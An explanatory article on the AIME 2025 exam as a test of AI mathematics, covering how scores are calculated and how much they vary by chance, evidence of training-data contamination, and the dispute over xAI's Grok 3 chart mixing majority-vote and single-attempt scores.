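# AIME 2025 as a test of AI mathematics, and the dispute over xAI's Grok 3 chart

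## The exam and how a model's score on it is calculated

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest for strong high-school mathematics students in the United States. AI companies also give it to their models and publish the scores as evidence of how well the models reason. As an AI test, "AIME 2025" means the two papers of February 2025, which have 30 problems in total. The problems were new, so models already on the market could not have trained on them. People disputed a chart of AIME 2025 results that the company xAI published for its Grok 3 model, and much of the dispute was about how to calculate a score.

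The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AIME as the second of three stages of competition. Students first take the AMC 10 or AMC 12, which are large multiple-choice contests. MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12 to the AIME, and the best of those go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad or its junior version. Under the formula in MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025), qualification for the olympiad depended on a student's AMC score plus ten times their AIME score. Unlike the AIME, the olympiad requires a written proof for each of its six problems, and students have nine hours over two days to complete it.

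The AIME has 15 problems, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, and requires no proofs. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. The problems generally get harder, and Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* puts the first few at about the level of the AMC 12. MAA sets a second paper for students who cannot make the main date, and it disqualifies anyone who sits both. MAA's *2024-25 AIME Thresholds Are Available* (2025) gives the dates as 6 February for AIME I and 12 February for AIME II. An AI model is tested on both papers, for a total of 30 problems.

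Because the answers are whole numbers, a short program can extract the final number from a response and compare it with the key, without anyone reading the working. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2025*, a version of the benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, prompts the model to write the word ANSWER followed by its result, and gives credit only for an exact match. A blind guess is very unlikely to be right, since there are a thousand possible answers. A model can also lose points for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. For example, if it reaches its output limit before answering, it scores zero on that problem.

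Only the final answer is scored, so the working earns no credit. The first problem of AIME I asks for the sum of all number bases *b* above 9 in which 17 divides 97. These numerals equal *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, so *b* + 7 has to divide 56. That leaves *b* = 21 and *b* = 49, and the answer is 70. A model that tried every base up to a hundred and then stopped would also write 70 and get the same point, without having ruled out larger bases. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a project that tests models on new contests, criticizes final-answer benchmarks in general because pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration can produce the right number. Conversely, a sound method with one arithmetic slip at the end earns nothing.

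Using a new exam reduces the risk of contamination, meaning the presence of test problems, or close versions of them, in the data a model was trained or tuned on. Decades of old AIME papers are on the internet with full solutions. Developers can also contaminate a test indirectly, by using scores on it to choose a model's settings or to choose between versions of a model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) cites evidence that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory.

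A model finished before 6 February 2025 cannot have memorised either of that month's exams. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for a Microsoft model that was released after the exam but whose training data was fixed beforehand. Models trained later could have seen the problems. Even an older model may have seen similar ones, because a contest problem can resemble one that has been in circulation for years. The MathArena team later checked for this.

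### Single attempts, votes and lucky hits

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same problem put to it twice can get two different answers. An evaluator therefore has to decide how many answers to collect and what to do with them. Three measures matter for AIME 2025:

- **pass@1** is the share of problems that the model gets right in one attempt. Evaluators usually run the whole exam several times and average the results.
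- **cons@64**, short for consensus at 64, is a vote. The model answers each problem 64 times, and the evaluator grades only the most common answer.
- **pass@64** counts a problem as solved if any one of 64 attempts is right.

Suppose an exam has just three problems, and suppose we know how often the model gives each answer.

| Problem | Share of samples with the right answer | Share with the most common wrong answer | pass@1 | cons@64 | pass@64 |
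|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% at most | 40% | right | solved |
| B | 30% | 50% | 30% | wrong | solved |
| C | 95% | 5% at most | 95% | right | solved |
| Whole exam | | | 55% | about 67% | about 100% |

On problem A the model is right only 40% of the time, but its wrong answers are scattered. The right answer gets about 26 of the 64 votes and no wrong answer gets many more than 6, so the right answer is almost certain to win. On problem B the model is right 30% of the time, but one wrong answer gets about 32 votes to the right answer's 19. The right answer would win that vote only about three times in a hundred, so voting loses nearly all of the 30% that single attempts would average. Voting hardly changes the score on problem C. The same model produced all three scores, but a reader who saw 55% on one chart and 67% on another might think they came from two models of rather different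 strength.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that with more and more samples, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. This takes more samples when the two leading answers are closer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva model, gives a rough rule that being 95% sure of the winner takes about four divided by the square of the gap between the two leading shares. A gap of 30 points, as on problem A, needs about 44 samples, and the 20-point gap on problem B needs 100. After that, extra votes change very little. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct, keeps rising because each new attempt is another chance to hit the right answer.

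In practice, models score much higher when one right answer among many is enough than when the majority answer must be right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. The majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases, while at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. A user could take a majority vote of 64 answers to a problem whose answer nobody knows, though this takes 64 times the computation of a single attempt. Pass@64 counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 answers is right, even though only someone with the answer key could pick that answer out.

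Companies were publishing AIME scores based on voting among several answers before 2025. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 in 2024, reported that the model scored 74% on AIME 2024 with a single sample per problem and 83% with consensus among 64 samples, a large difference on this exam. OpenAI drew the single-sample score as a solid bar and the consensus score as a shaded region, so readers could tell them apart. Abdin and colleagues found a similar effect on AIME 2025, where drawing many answers in parallel lifted their small models above the baseline score of o3-mini, the larger OpenAI model whose solutions they had used as training data.

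The number 64 can be ambiguous, because an evaluator who runs the exam 64 times may either average the scores or take a majority vote on each question. The average is still a pass@1 score, but it varies less by chance than the score from a single run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that majority voting changes the expected score, while averaging does not.

### How far a score can move by chance

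The exam has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Robert and Qader say that two runs of the same model that differ only in random seed can score up to 15 points apart, and that a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

Averaging several runs reduces the uncertainty in a score, and the uncertainty that remains is usually expressed as a 95% interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula. For a score *p* from *n* independent right-or-wrong answers, the interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that sits the 30 problems four times and gets 104 of its 120 answers right scores 86.7%. If all 120 answers count as independent, the formula gives about ±6.1 points. If only the 30 problems count as independent, it gives about ±12.2 points.

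The narrower figure estimates how far the score might move if the model took the same 30 problems another four times. It tends to be too wide, because problems that the model always solves or always fails add no randomness. The wider figure applies to how well the model would do on other problems of the same kind. It also accounts for the choice of problems, since a different 30 might have suited the model better or worse. Wang calls the error from the model's varying answers prediction noise and the error from the choice of questions data noise.

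A model could score 86.7% by solving the same 26 problems every time and failing the other 4. Re-running it would give the same score, but another year's papers might contain two problems of the kind it fails, or seven, so ±12.2 is the right margin for its general ability. Another model could get the same score by having an 86.7% chance of solving each problem. Its 120 answers would be independent trials, and ±6.1 would be correct even for a new paper. Real models fall between these extremes, so for general ability ±12.2 is an outer limit and ±6.1 is too small. For this reason, Miller warns against pooling repeated answers and recommends averaging each question's answers first, then measuring the spread across questions.

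Published error bars follow both conventions. Balunovic and colleagues report 86.67% ± 6.1 for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, which fits a count of 120. Inspect Evals lists GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, at 26.7% with a standard error of 8.2 points, which fits a count of 30 and gives an interval of about ±16 points. Both conventions become unreliable for scores near 100%. For a score of 95%, the 30-problem formula would put the upper end of the interval at almost 103%.

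Comparing two models is slightly easier because both take the same exam. If two scores near 86.7% on 30 problems are treated as uncorrelated, the difference between them has an interval of about ±17 percentage points. But models tend to miss the same problems. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 across problems, the interval shrinks to about ±12 points. Both Miller and Wang recommend this paired comparison, but it requires each model's result on every problem, which a chart of overall percentages doesn't include.

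The best direct measurement of how much AIME 2025 scores vary between runs comes from Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft, who ran several models through the exam 50 times each with the same prompt and settings. Single runs of o3-mini scored from 70% to 100%, and those of an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, from 30% to 70%. Averages of five runs varied less, but two such averages for the same model could still differ by up to 5 to 10 points, which the researchers considered enough to make side-by-side comparisons unreliable. This fits the standard deviations they report for AIME 2025, which range from 4.3 to 6.3 points and imply that two five-run averages for the same model would be within about 5 to 8 points of each other 95% of the time.

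They measured a score of 82.5% for o3-mini at its high setting over 50 runs, four points below the MathArena score for what should be the same model. Chance could explain the gap, though the two teams may also have used different prompts.

More runs do solve this part of the problem. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, gave AIME 2025 to four small DeepSeek models 64 times each, averaged each model's scores, and then repeated the process. No model's two averages differed by more than 0.4 points. But scores on AIME problems changed by up to 3.9 points, more than one problem is worth, when the team switched between public copies of the exam that put the diagrams into text differently. Re-running a model on the same copy would not reveal this effect, however many times it was done.

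## MathArena's tests and the search for earlier versions of the problems

MathArena published scores for AIME I the day after the exam. It is a project of ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University. The team copies each new contest's problems into a standard format, checks them for typos and gives them to models before developers have had much chance to train on them. Balunovic and colleagues put the delay before testing at a few hours to a few days. A company could in theory update a closed model with the new problems in that time, but the researchers point out that training normally takes much longer.

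Each model answers every problem four times, at the settings its developer recommends, and its score is the average, a pass@1 score with no voting. The prompt asks for the final answer in a box, and a program extracts it and compares it with the key. One misread answer would move a model's AIME score by 0.8 points, so MathArena's team added checks. Its software flags very short responses, which an output limit may have cut off, and responses where the right number appears in the working but the program failed to extract it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash separately judges whether each answer matches the key. Team members read the flagged responses and any on which the program and Gemini disagree. On the public leaderboard, a warning sign marks models released after the contest.

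The table gives MathArena's AIME 2025 scores for some models released before the exam, along with their scores on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder contest held the same month.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| *Top 1% of human entrants* | *84.4%* | *66.8%* |
| o1 (medium) | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 76.7% | 53.3% |
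| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| o3-mini (low) | 48.3% | 28.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 33.3% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 5.8% |

These scores were impressive at the time, though later models soon passed them. On its high setting, o3-mini did slightly better than the top 1% of the human entrants, who had already qualified through the AMC. But thirty problems were too few to settle the order of the leading models. Comparing models problem by problem, the MathArena team could only place o3-mini (high) between 4th and 24th of the 51 models it eventually tested, o1 between 13th and 25th, and DeepSeek-R1 between 25th and 33rd.

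The big gap was between reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of working before answering, and ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, and R1 scored 45 points higher. The three o3-mini scores are even more informative because they come from one model, with the same training data, using different amounts of computation. Its score rose from 48.3% to 86.7% as it used more. A model that had stored the answers would not need more working to produce them, but it might need more to adapt a method it remembered, so the rise doesn't rule out help from similar problems in the training data.

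### The comparison with AIME 2024

Models that had memorised old exams should do worse on a new one. In February 2025, one blogger concluded that scores on the new AIME I were in line with those on the 2024 exam, which eased some of the worry about contamination. The MathArena team took a similar view, and Balunovic and colleagues still write that they showed in February that reasoning models' performance on older contests "generalizes well to newer ones".

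The paper also reports strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. The team plotted each model's 2024 score against its 2025 score and used human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if students at a certain rank scored 60% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, a model that scores 65% on the 2025 exam should score about 60% on the 2024 one, and a higher 2024 score is suspicious. Most models beat their expected 2024 score by 10% to 20%, presumably meaning percentage points, since the chart shows percentage scores.

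Both readings can be accurate. In the example above, a model that scored 65% in both years would look consistent to someone comparing raw scores, but after the adjustment its score on the old exam would look five points too high. The blogger also looked at 15 problems and mainly at OpenAI's two strongest models, while the later comparison covered both exam papers and many more models. On 15 problems, a gap of 10 to 20 points is only one and a half to three problems.

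QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was the outlier. It beat its expected score by "nearly 60%", which the MathArena team calls extreme contamination. It is unclear whether this figure means percentage points or a relative increase. The model scored 33.3% on AIME 2025, so its expected score on the older exam was probably close to that, and another 60 points would put its actual score at around 90%. Alibaba reported only 50% on the AIME when it released the model. Either MathArena's run went far better than Alibaba's, or the 60% is a relative increase, which would fit a score of about 50%. In that case, the margins for the other models might also be relative, and smaller in points than they appear.

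The adjustment also assumes that problems equally hard for people are equally hard for models, but there is good reason to doubt this. Problem 4 of AIME I requires counting the whole-number points on two lines, which have 67 and 51 points. The lines cross at the origin, so the answer is 117, but some students counted that point twice and wrote 118. The leading models didn't make this mistake. In geometry, Balunovic and colleagues found that most correct solutions used brute-force coordinates, where a good student might look for a neat construction. A problem that people find hard because the construction is hard to spot may therefore be routine for a model that uses coordinates.

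The mix of subjects also affects a model's score. Across MathArena's contests, DeepSeek-R1 got 78.3% of number theory problems right and 52.6% of combinatorics problems. Replacing three number theory problems on an exam with three combinatorics problems would lower its expected score by about 2.6 points, even if students found both versions equally hard. That difference is too small to explain a gap of 10 to 20 points, but problems within a subject vary too.

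The best support for contamination is that the gap was much smaller between HMMT 2024 and HMMT 2025. HMMT is less prominent than the AIME, so its problems are less likely to be in training sets. An unreliable human adjustment could easily have produced a large gap there too, although this is a single pair of exams. Robert and Qader also cite the more direct evidence that some models can complete AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. I am fairly confident that old AIME problems helped some models, but much less confident about how many points they added.

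Vals AI, a company that tests models, also found that models did significantly better on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one, and called this "suspicious". *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi, 2025) reports that models also do worse on newer problems from an online mathematics forum, and suggests that the older ones may have been in the models' training data. Neither comparison rules out the possibility that the newer problems were harder.

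A model's score can also drop mainly because it doesn't finish its reasoning, rather than because it reasons wrongly. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested a small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and all 30 from 2025, cutting off each response at 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model scored 58.5% on the old problems and 36.7% on the new ones. It finished 11 of the 2025 problems, all correctly, and got the other 19 wrong because it didn't finish its working.

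On the old problems, 6.6% of the unfinished responses still had the right answer, which the researchers attributed to partial memorisation. None of the 19 unfinished responses on AIME 2025 had the right answer. This difference is weak evidence, because even at a rate of 6.6%, a set of 19 responses would contain no right answers about 27% of the time.

### Eight problems with similar versions online

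The day after AIME I, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher who co-wrote Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning report, commented on MathArena's first scores. Papailiopoulos had expected the small models to fail badly, but they scored 25% to 50%. Papailiopoulos found it hard to believe that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could solve such problems when it couldn't multiply three-digit numbers, and searched for earlier versions of them with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report. The tool found the first problem of AIME I on Quora, a question-and-answer site.

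Problem 1 of the 2025 AIME I asks for the sum of the bases *b* in which 17 divides 97, which means that *b* + 7 must divide 9*b* + 7. Since 9(*b* + 7) is 56 more than 9*b* + 7, *b* + 7 must be a factor of 56. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* adds the two possible bases, 21 and 49, to get 70. The Quora question asks in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. This is the same problem with the first step already done, and anyone who remembered the two bases would only have to add them.

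Balunovic and colleagues on the MathArena team later used Deep Research to look for earlier versions of the other problems. Counting two matches that Papailiopoulos reported, they list similar problems online for 8 of the 30: problems 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 of AIME I, and problems 2, 7 and 10 of AIME II. Six of the matches are on Mathematics Stack Exchange. The team found only one match for HMMT. These results show that they overstate the case when they write elsewhere in the paper that contest organisers' vetting for originality ensures that similar problems have not appeared before.

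Some of the matches are much looser than the one on Quora. The task in Problem 2 of AIME II, number 17 on MathArena's list, is to find the sum of all positive integers *n* such that *n* + 2 divides 3(*n* + 3)(*n*² + 9). Dividing *n* + 3 by *n* + 2 leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing *n*² + 9 by *n* + 2 leaves 13, because *n*² + 9 equals (*n* + 2)(*n* − 2) + 13. So *n* + 2 must divide 3 × 1 × 13 = 39, and *n* is 1, 11 or 37. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME II Problems/Problem 2* gives the sum as 49.

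The listed match asks for all positive integers *n* such that *n* + 3 divides *n*² + 27. A University of Cambridge exercise has the same question and the same solution: *n* + 3 must divide 36, so *n* is 1, 3, 6, 9, 15 or 33. Those numbers add up to 67, so a model that had memorised them would get problem 1 wrong. It could reuse only the method of finding the remainder and listing its factors, which also works for problem 1.

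### How much the similar problems could matter

With a score of 86.7%, o3-mini (high) solved an average of 26 of the 30 problems. Even if it always solved the eight problems with online matches, it also solved an average of 18 of the other 22, or 82%. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1 solved an average of at least 13 of the 22, or 59%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 20%, an average of six problems, all of which could have been among the eight with online matches. The same is true of any model that scored below 26.7%, including GPT-4o.

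This is only a bound and doesn't prove that the small model memorised anything. Weak models tend to solve the easiest problems whether or not there are copies online, and a web page may never have been in a model's training data. Problem 10 of AIME I, about filling a 3-by-9 grid, has a match on Mathematics Stack Exchange, but in the first results only OpenAI's models got it right in all four attempts.

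The MathArena team replied that the matches are mostly for easier problems and do not affect the overall results. All eight matched problems are among the first ten on their exams, and AIME problems generally get harder as the exam goes on, which supports the first claim. The second claim is reasonable for the leading models, but less so for the small models that had surprised Papailiopoulos, because a model that scores 20% may have solved little except easy problems.

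It is also debatable whether solving a near-copy should count against a model. Students prepare for the AIME by practising on old problems, and nobody considers it cheating when a familiar idea comes up. Papailiopoulos was sympathetic to the argument that solving a problem after seeing a close but inexact version is still generalisation, but also thought that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for right answers, might be strengthening the model's memories as well as its mathematical skills.

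Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues studied a version of this worry in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They define "soft contamination" as training on problems that are worded differently from a test problem but have the same core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The looser match for problem 17 might well count under that definition. The researchers searched part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found such duplicates for 76% of the problems in a programming-contest benchmark and for every problem in a simpler one. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

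They also measured how the duplicates affect scores. They took MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries, and trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half its questions. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by as much on the other half, which they had not reworked. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed 500 duplicates into 10,000 training examples. Three small models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than when trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse.

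This makes the 18-of-22 calculation less reassuring, because the calculation assumes that an online match helps a model only with the matching problem. In the MuSR experiments, practice on some questions helped with the rest of the test. Decades of old AIME problems could have helped models with all 30 new ones in the same way. But Spiesberger and colleagues did not test the AIME or any other mathematics contest, and their results varied. Reworked logic puzzles barely helped on a logic benchmark and sometimes lowered scores, while gains on the simpler programming benchmark carried over to a different programming test.

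They recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, to see whether a high score carries over. HMMT can serve as a rough second benchmark for AIME 2025. Models ranked almost identically on the two contests, with a correlation above 97%. o3-mini (high) scored 19 points lower on HMMT than on AIME, about the same as the 18-point drop for the top 1% of human entrants. DeepSeek-R1 dropped 28 points and o1 dropped 33. These larger drops might mean that the two models had a particular advantage on AIME-style problems, but students who scored 70% or 80% on the AIME may have dropped just as much on HMMT, which is harder.

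## The dispute over xAI's Grok 3 chart

Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok 3 in a livestream on 17 February 2025, five days after AIME II. Its two reasoning models, Grok 3 (Think) and the smaller Grok 3 mini (Think), were still in training. According to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), Musk called the release "kind of a beta" and suggested that anyone who wanted a more polished version wait a week. But xAI's chart of AIME 2025 scores showed both models scoring higher than OpenAI's o3-mini (high).

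The scores in the livestream were 93 for Grok 3, 90 for Grok 3 mini and 87 for o3-mini (high), according to PromptLayer's *Grok 3 vs o3 Comparison* (2025), a software vendor's blog post. The two Grok scores were cons@64, the majority vote over 64 answers, while o3-mini's score was an average of single attempts. xAI split each Grok bar in two. The lower part ended at the model's pass@1 score, and a light blue part continued up to the result of the vote. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives more exact values:

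| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | no score on the chart |

Grok 3 has the tallest bar in the chart, followed by Grok 3 mini and then o3-mini (high). The order reverses for single-attempt scores, with o3-mini (high) leading Grok 3 by 9.3 points, or almost three problems.

Voting raised Grok 3's score by 16 percentage points, or nearly five of the 30 problems, to 93.3%, which corresponds to 28 problems. Grok 3 mini's 90.8% corresponds to 27¼ problems. A single round of voting on each problem can't produce a fraction, so xAI probably averaged several rounds.

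The 86.6% for o3-mini came from MathArena's tests. Balunovic and colleagues list the Grok 3 announcement among the company releases that cited their results.

### The missing vote for o3-mini

LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reports an OpenAI employee's complaint that xAI's chart omitted o3-mini (high)'s cons@64 score. There was probably no such score to include. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, before the exam, so the launch page could only cover AIME 2024, and MathArena doesn't use voting. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* later gave a voted score on AIME 2025, but it was for the newer o4-mini, used only eight answers, and allowed the model a Python interpreter. No cons@64 score for o3-mini (high) on AIME 2025 seems to have been published since, though a research paper may contain one.

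xAI could probably have produced the missing score itself. OpenAI was already selling access to o3-mini to some developers, and Balunovic and colleagues put the average cost of one run of o3-mini (high) through a contest at $1.92. At that price, 64 runs would cost about $120.

The effect of voting on other models gives a rough estimate of what o3-mini (high) would have scored with it. On AIME 2024, voting closed 35% of the gap between o1's single-attempt score and a perfect one. On AIME 2025, it closed 49% of the gap for Grok 3 mini and 70% for Grok 3. If it had closed a similar share for o3-mini (high), the model would have scored between 91% and 96%. This estimate is crude, since voting can also lower a score. Grok 3's 93.3% falls near the middle of that range, so a chart that used voting for every model could have shown either company ahead.

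### The objections and xAI's reply

xAI published its written announcement on 19 February. The day before, an X user called wh was still guessing at the meaning of the light blue parts. If they were "best of N scores", wh wrote, then Grok 3's reasoning was at about the level of OpenAI's o1, and xAI was about nine months behind.

The comparison with o1 was about right for this exam. MathArena's score for o1 on its medium setting was 81.7%, close to Grok 3 mini's 82% and a little above Grok 3's 77.3%. The nine-month figure is harder to justify from these scores. OpenAI had announced o1 only five months earlier. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a blog post on MathArena's first results, judged o1 and o3-mini (high) roughly comparable.

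Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, made a much stronger accusation on 20 February. He wrote that the Grok team had incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals" and that o3-mini was better than Grok 3 "in every eval". He also called Grok 3 a decent model that xAI had no need to oversell.

The claim about every evaluation was too broad, at least if it included Grok 3 mini. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini (high) on AIME 2024, the science test GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench, but not on AIME 2025. xAI also did not understate its rival's score on AIME 2024. Its livestream chart gave o3-mini (high) 87%, while OpenAI (2025) reports 83.6% in its own launch chart.

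Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered Power the same day: "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". He attached an image of AIME 2024 results. OpenAI had drawn its charts this way, with solid and shaded bars, since it announced o1 in September 2024, including when it launched o3-mini less than three weeks before the Grok 3 livestream.

But OpenAI had compared its models differently. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI gave both kinds of AIME 2024 score for all three models:

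| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so a reader who confused the columns would still have ranked the models correctly. Data Phoenix points out that in the o3-mini chart, the older model was the one scored with voting. OpenAI was showing that o3-mini (high), using single attempts, could beat o1 even when o1 had the benefit of voting. This mismatch made OpenAI's new model look worse by comparison, while xAI's made its new models look better. OpenAI's charts also included only its own models, so no competitor was put at a disadvantage. Babuschkin was right about how xAI drew the bars, but this doesn't answer the complaint about which models were scored with voting.

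### How much the label excuses

xAI's written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), attributes the headline 93.3% to "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Anyone who knew the abbreviation could tell that this was a voted score, and could then compare the lower parts of the Grok bars, which showed single-attempt scores, with the bar for o3-mini. Since xAI disclosed both the method and the single-attempt scores, "cheat" is too strong a word.

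Readers still have to interpret the label themselves, because the announcement's text doesn't explain what cons@64 means or mention that o3-mini's score came from single attempts. It also gives Grok 3 mini's 95.8% on AIME 2024 without saying how xAI calculated it. xAI had reason to expect misreadings, because two months earlier the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that people often missed what the shading in OpenAI's charts meant. Readers who missed it on xAI's chart would rank the models in the wrong order. xAI could have ranked them fairly without new tests, because it already had single-attempt scores for all three models.

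### The cost of an answer

The day after the livestream, Lambert raised a different problem in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*. Without details of what the shaded regions show, nobody can tell how much computation each model used to get its score. A vote over 64 answers takes 64 times the computation of a single answer, but on the chart it just looks like the same model doing slightly better. Ordinary users were also unlikely to get a vote of that size. Lambert had written about OpenAI's models in December, and expected most users to get something between a single answer and a vote over ten.

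Comparing single attempts doesn't equalise computation either, because a model can write more working on its high setting and it still counts as one attempt. MathArena's tests had shown how much o3-mini gained from that setting, so part of its lead over the Grok models might come from using more computation on each answer. Teortaxes, an X user whose plot of the scores had contributed to the dispute, thought that Grok looked good on the plot and that OpenAI's "pass@1" for o3-mini (high) deserved more scrutiny.

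In MathArena's later figures, one run of Grok 3 mini (high), the smaller Grok model, through a contest cost an average of $0.34, against $1.92 for o3-mini (high). The averages cover somewhat different contests, and a company's prices may not reflect how much computation it uses. Still, at those prices five runs of Grok 3 mini would cost less than one run of o3-mini, so a five-answer vote by Grok 3 mini could reasonably have been compared with a single answer from o3-mini. The 64-answer vote that xAI charted would have cost about eleven times as much as one run of o3-mini.

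### What the single-attempt scores show

Grok 3 mini, on its high setting, scored 81.7% on AIME 2025 when MathArena tested it, almost the same as xAI's own pass@1 figure of 82%. The model may have changed between the tests because xAI was still training it, but the agreement suggests that the lower part of the model's bar was accurate. Balunovic and colleagues do not list a result for the larger Grok 3 (Think), so there was no similar check on its scores of 77.3% and 93.3%.

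The corrected order is much less certain than the argument on X made it sound. These are the independent scores for the two smaller models:

| Test | o3-mini (high) | Grok 3 mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| MathArena, AIME 2025 | 86.7% ± 6.1 | 81.7% ± 6.9 |
| MathArena, HMMT February 2025 | 67.5% | 74.2% |
| Vals AI, AIME 2024 and 2025 combined* | 86.5% | 85.0% |

*Vals AI lists these models as "o3 Mini" and "Grok 3 Mini Reasoning", without a setting.

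On AIME 2025, the two intervals overlap by about eight points. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but the five-point gap has a margin of error of about ±9 points even if all 120 answers from each model are treated as independent. MathArena's problem-by-problem comparison is a better test. It places o3-mini (high) between 4th and 24th of 51 models and Grok 3 mini (high) between 14th and 25th, which means that 13 models did significantly better than Grok 3 mini. o3-mini was probably not one of them, because 14 models scored higher than it did.

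Other measurements narrow the gap or reverse it. O3-mini (high) averaged 82.5% over Microsoft's fifty runs, half a point above xAI's figure for Grok 3 mini. Vals AI ran each year's exam eight times and found the two models 1.5 points apart, although its average includes the older problems, which both could have seen in training. On HMMT, Grok 3 mini was ahead by almost seven points. Across AIME 2025 and HMMT, Grok 3 mini averaged 78% and o3-mini averaged 77%.

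The evidence is stronger that o3-mini (high) beat the larger Grok 3 (Think) in single attempts, since it led by 9.3 points on xAI's chart. But with only 30 problems, the difference between two such scores has a margin of error of about ±14 points even if the models tend to miss the same problems, so the lead might not hold on another year's exam. Comparing single attempts therefore removes the support for xAI's order but doesn't establish the opposite one.

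### Whether Grok 3 could have seen the exam

The release dates also favour o3-mini, which came out before the exam. Grok 3 came out after both papers, and xAI was still training it.

xAI described the exam on 19 February as having come out "just 7 days ago on Feb 12th". That is true only of AIME II. The 15 problems of AIME I had been public for about eleven days by the time of the livestream, and the other 15 for about five.

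MathArena argues that a few days are too short for training. That is a good reason to trust scores from finished models, but a weaker one for a model still in training, especially one that xAI said it would update daily. xAI could also have used AIME 2025 scores to choose which version of the model to release.

There is no evidence that xAI trained Grok 3 on the answers or chose a version by its AIME score, and the scores give some reason to doubt the first. A model that had memorised the answers should get nearly all the problems right in a single attempt, but Grok 3 missed almost a quarter of them and Grok 3 mini almost a fifth. Grok 3 mini also scored only 7.5 points lower on the harder HMMT than on AIME 2025, while o3-mini scored 19 points lower. Special preparation for the AIME would normally produce a larger drop, unless the HMMT problems were in the training data too. Choosing a version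 by its AIME score would be harder to detect, since it might add only a point or two.

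## Scores at later launches and the approach to 100 percent

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, five weeks after the Grok 3 livestream. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) claimed that the model led on AIME 2025 without costly techniques such as majority voting. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives its score as 86.7% and lists Grok 3's scores on separate rows, 77.3% for single attempts and 93.3% for multiple attempts. Any lead was small, because MathArena's score for o3-mini (high) was also 86.7%.

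The first perfect scores came in April, but only from models that could run Python code and submit the most common of several answers. The table shows the scores companies announced for the main models, with and without Python.

| Model | Launch (2025) | Without tools | With Python | How the model produced its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | 86.7% | | Single attempts |
| o3 | April | 88.9% | 98.4% | Single attempts; 100% with Python and a vote over eight answers |
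| o4-mini | April | 92.7% | 99.5% | Single attempts; 100% with Python and a vote over eight answers |
| Grok 4 | July | 91.7% | 98.4% (doubtful) | One model |
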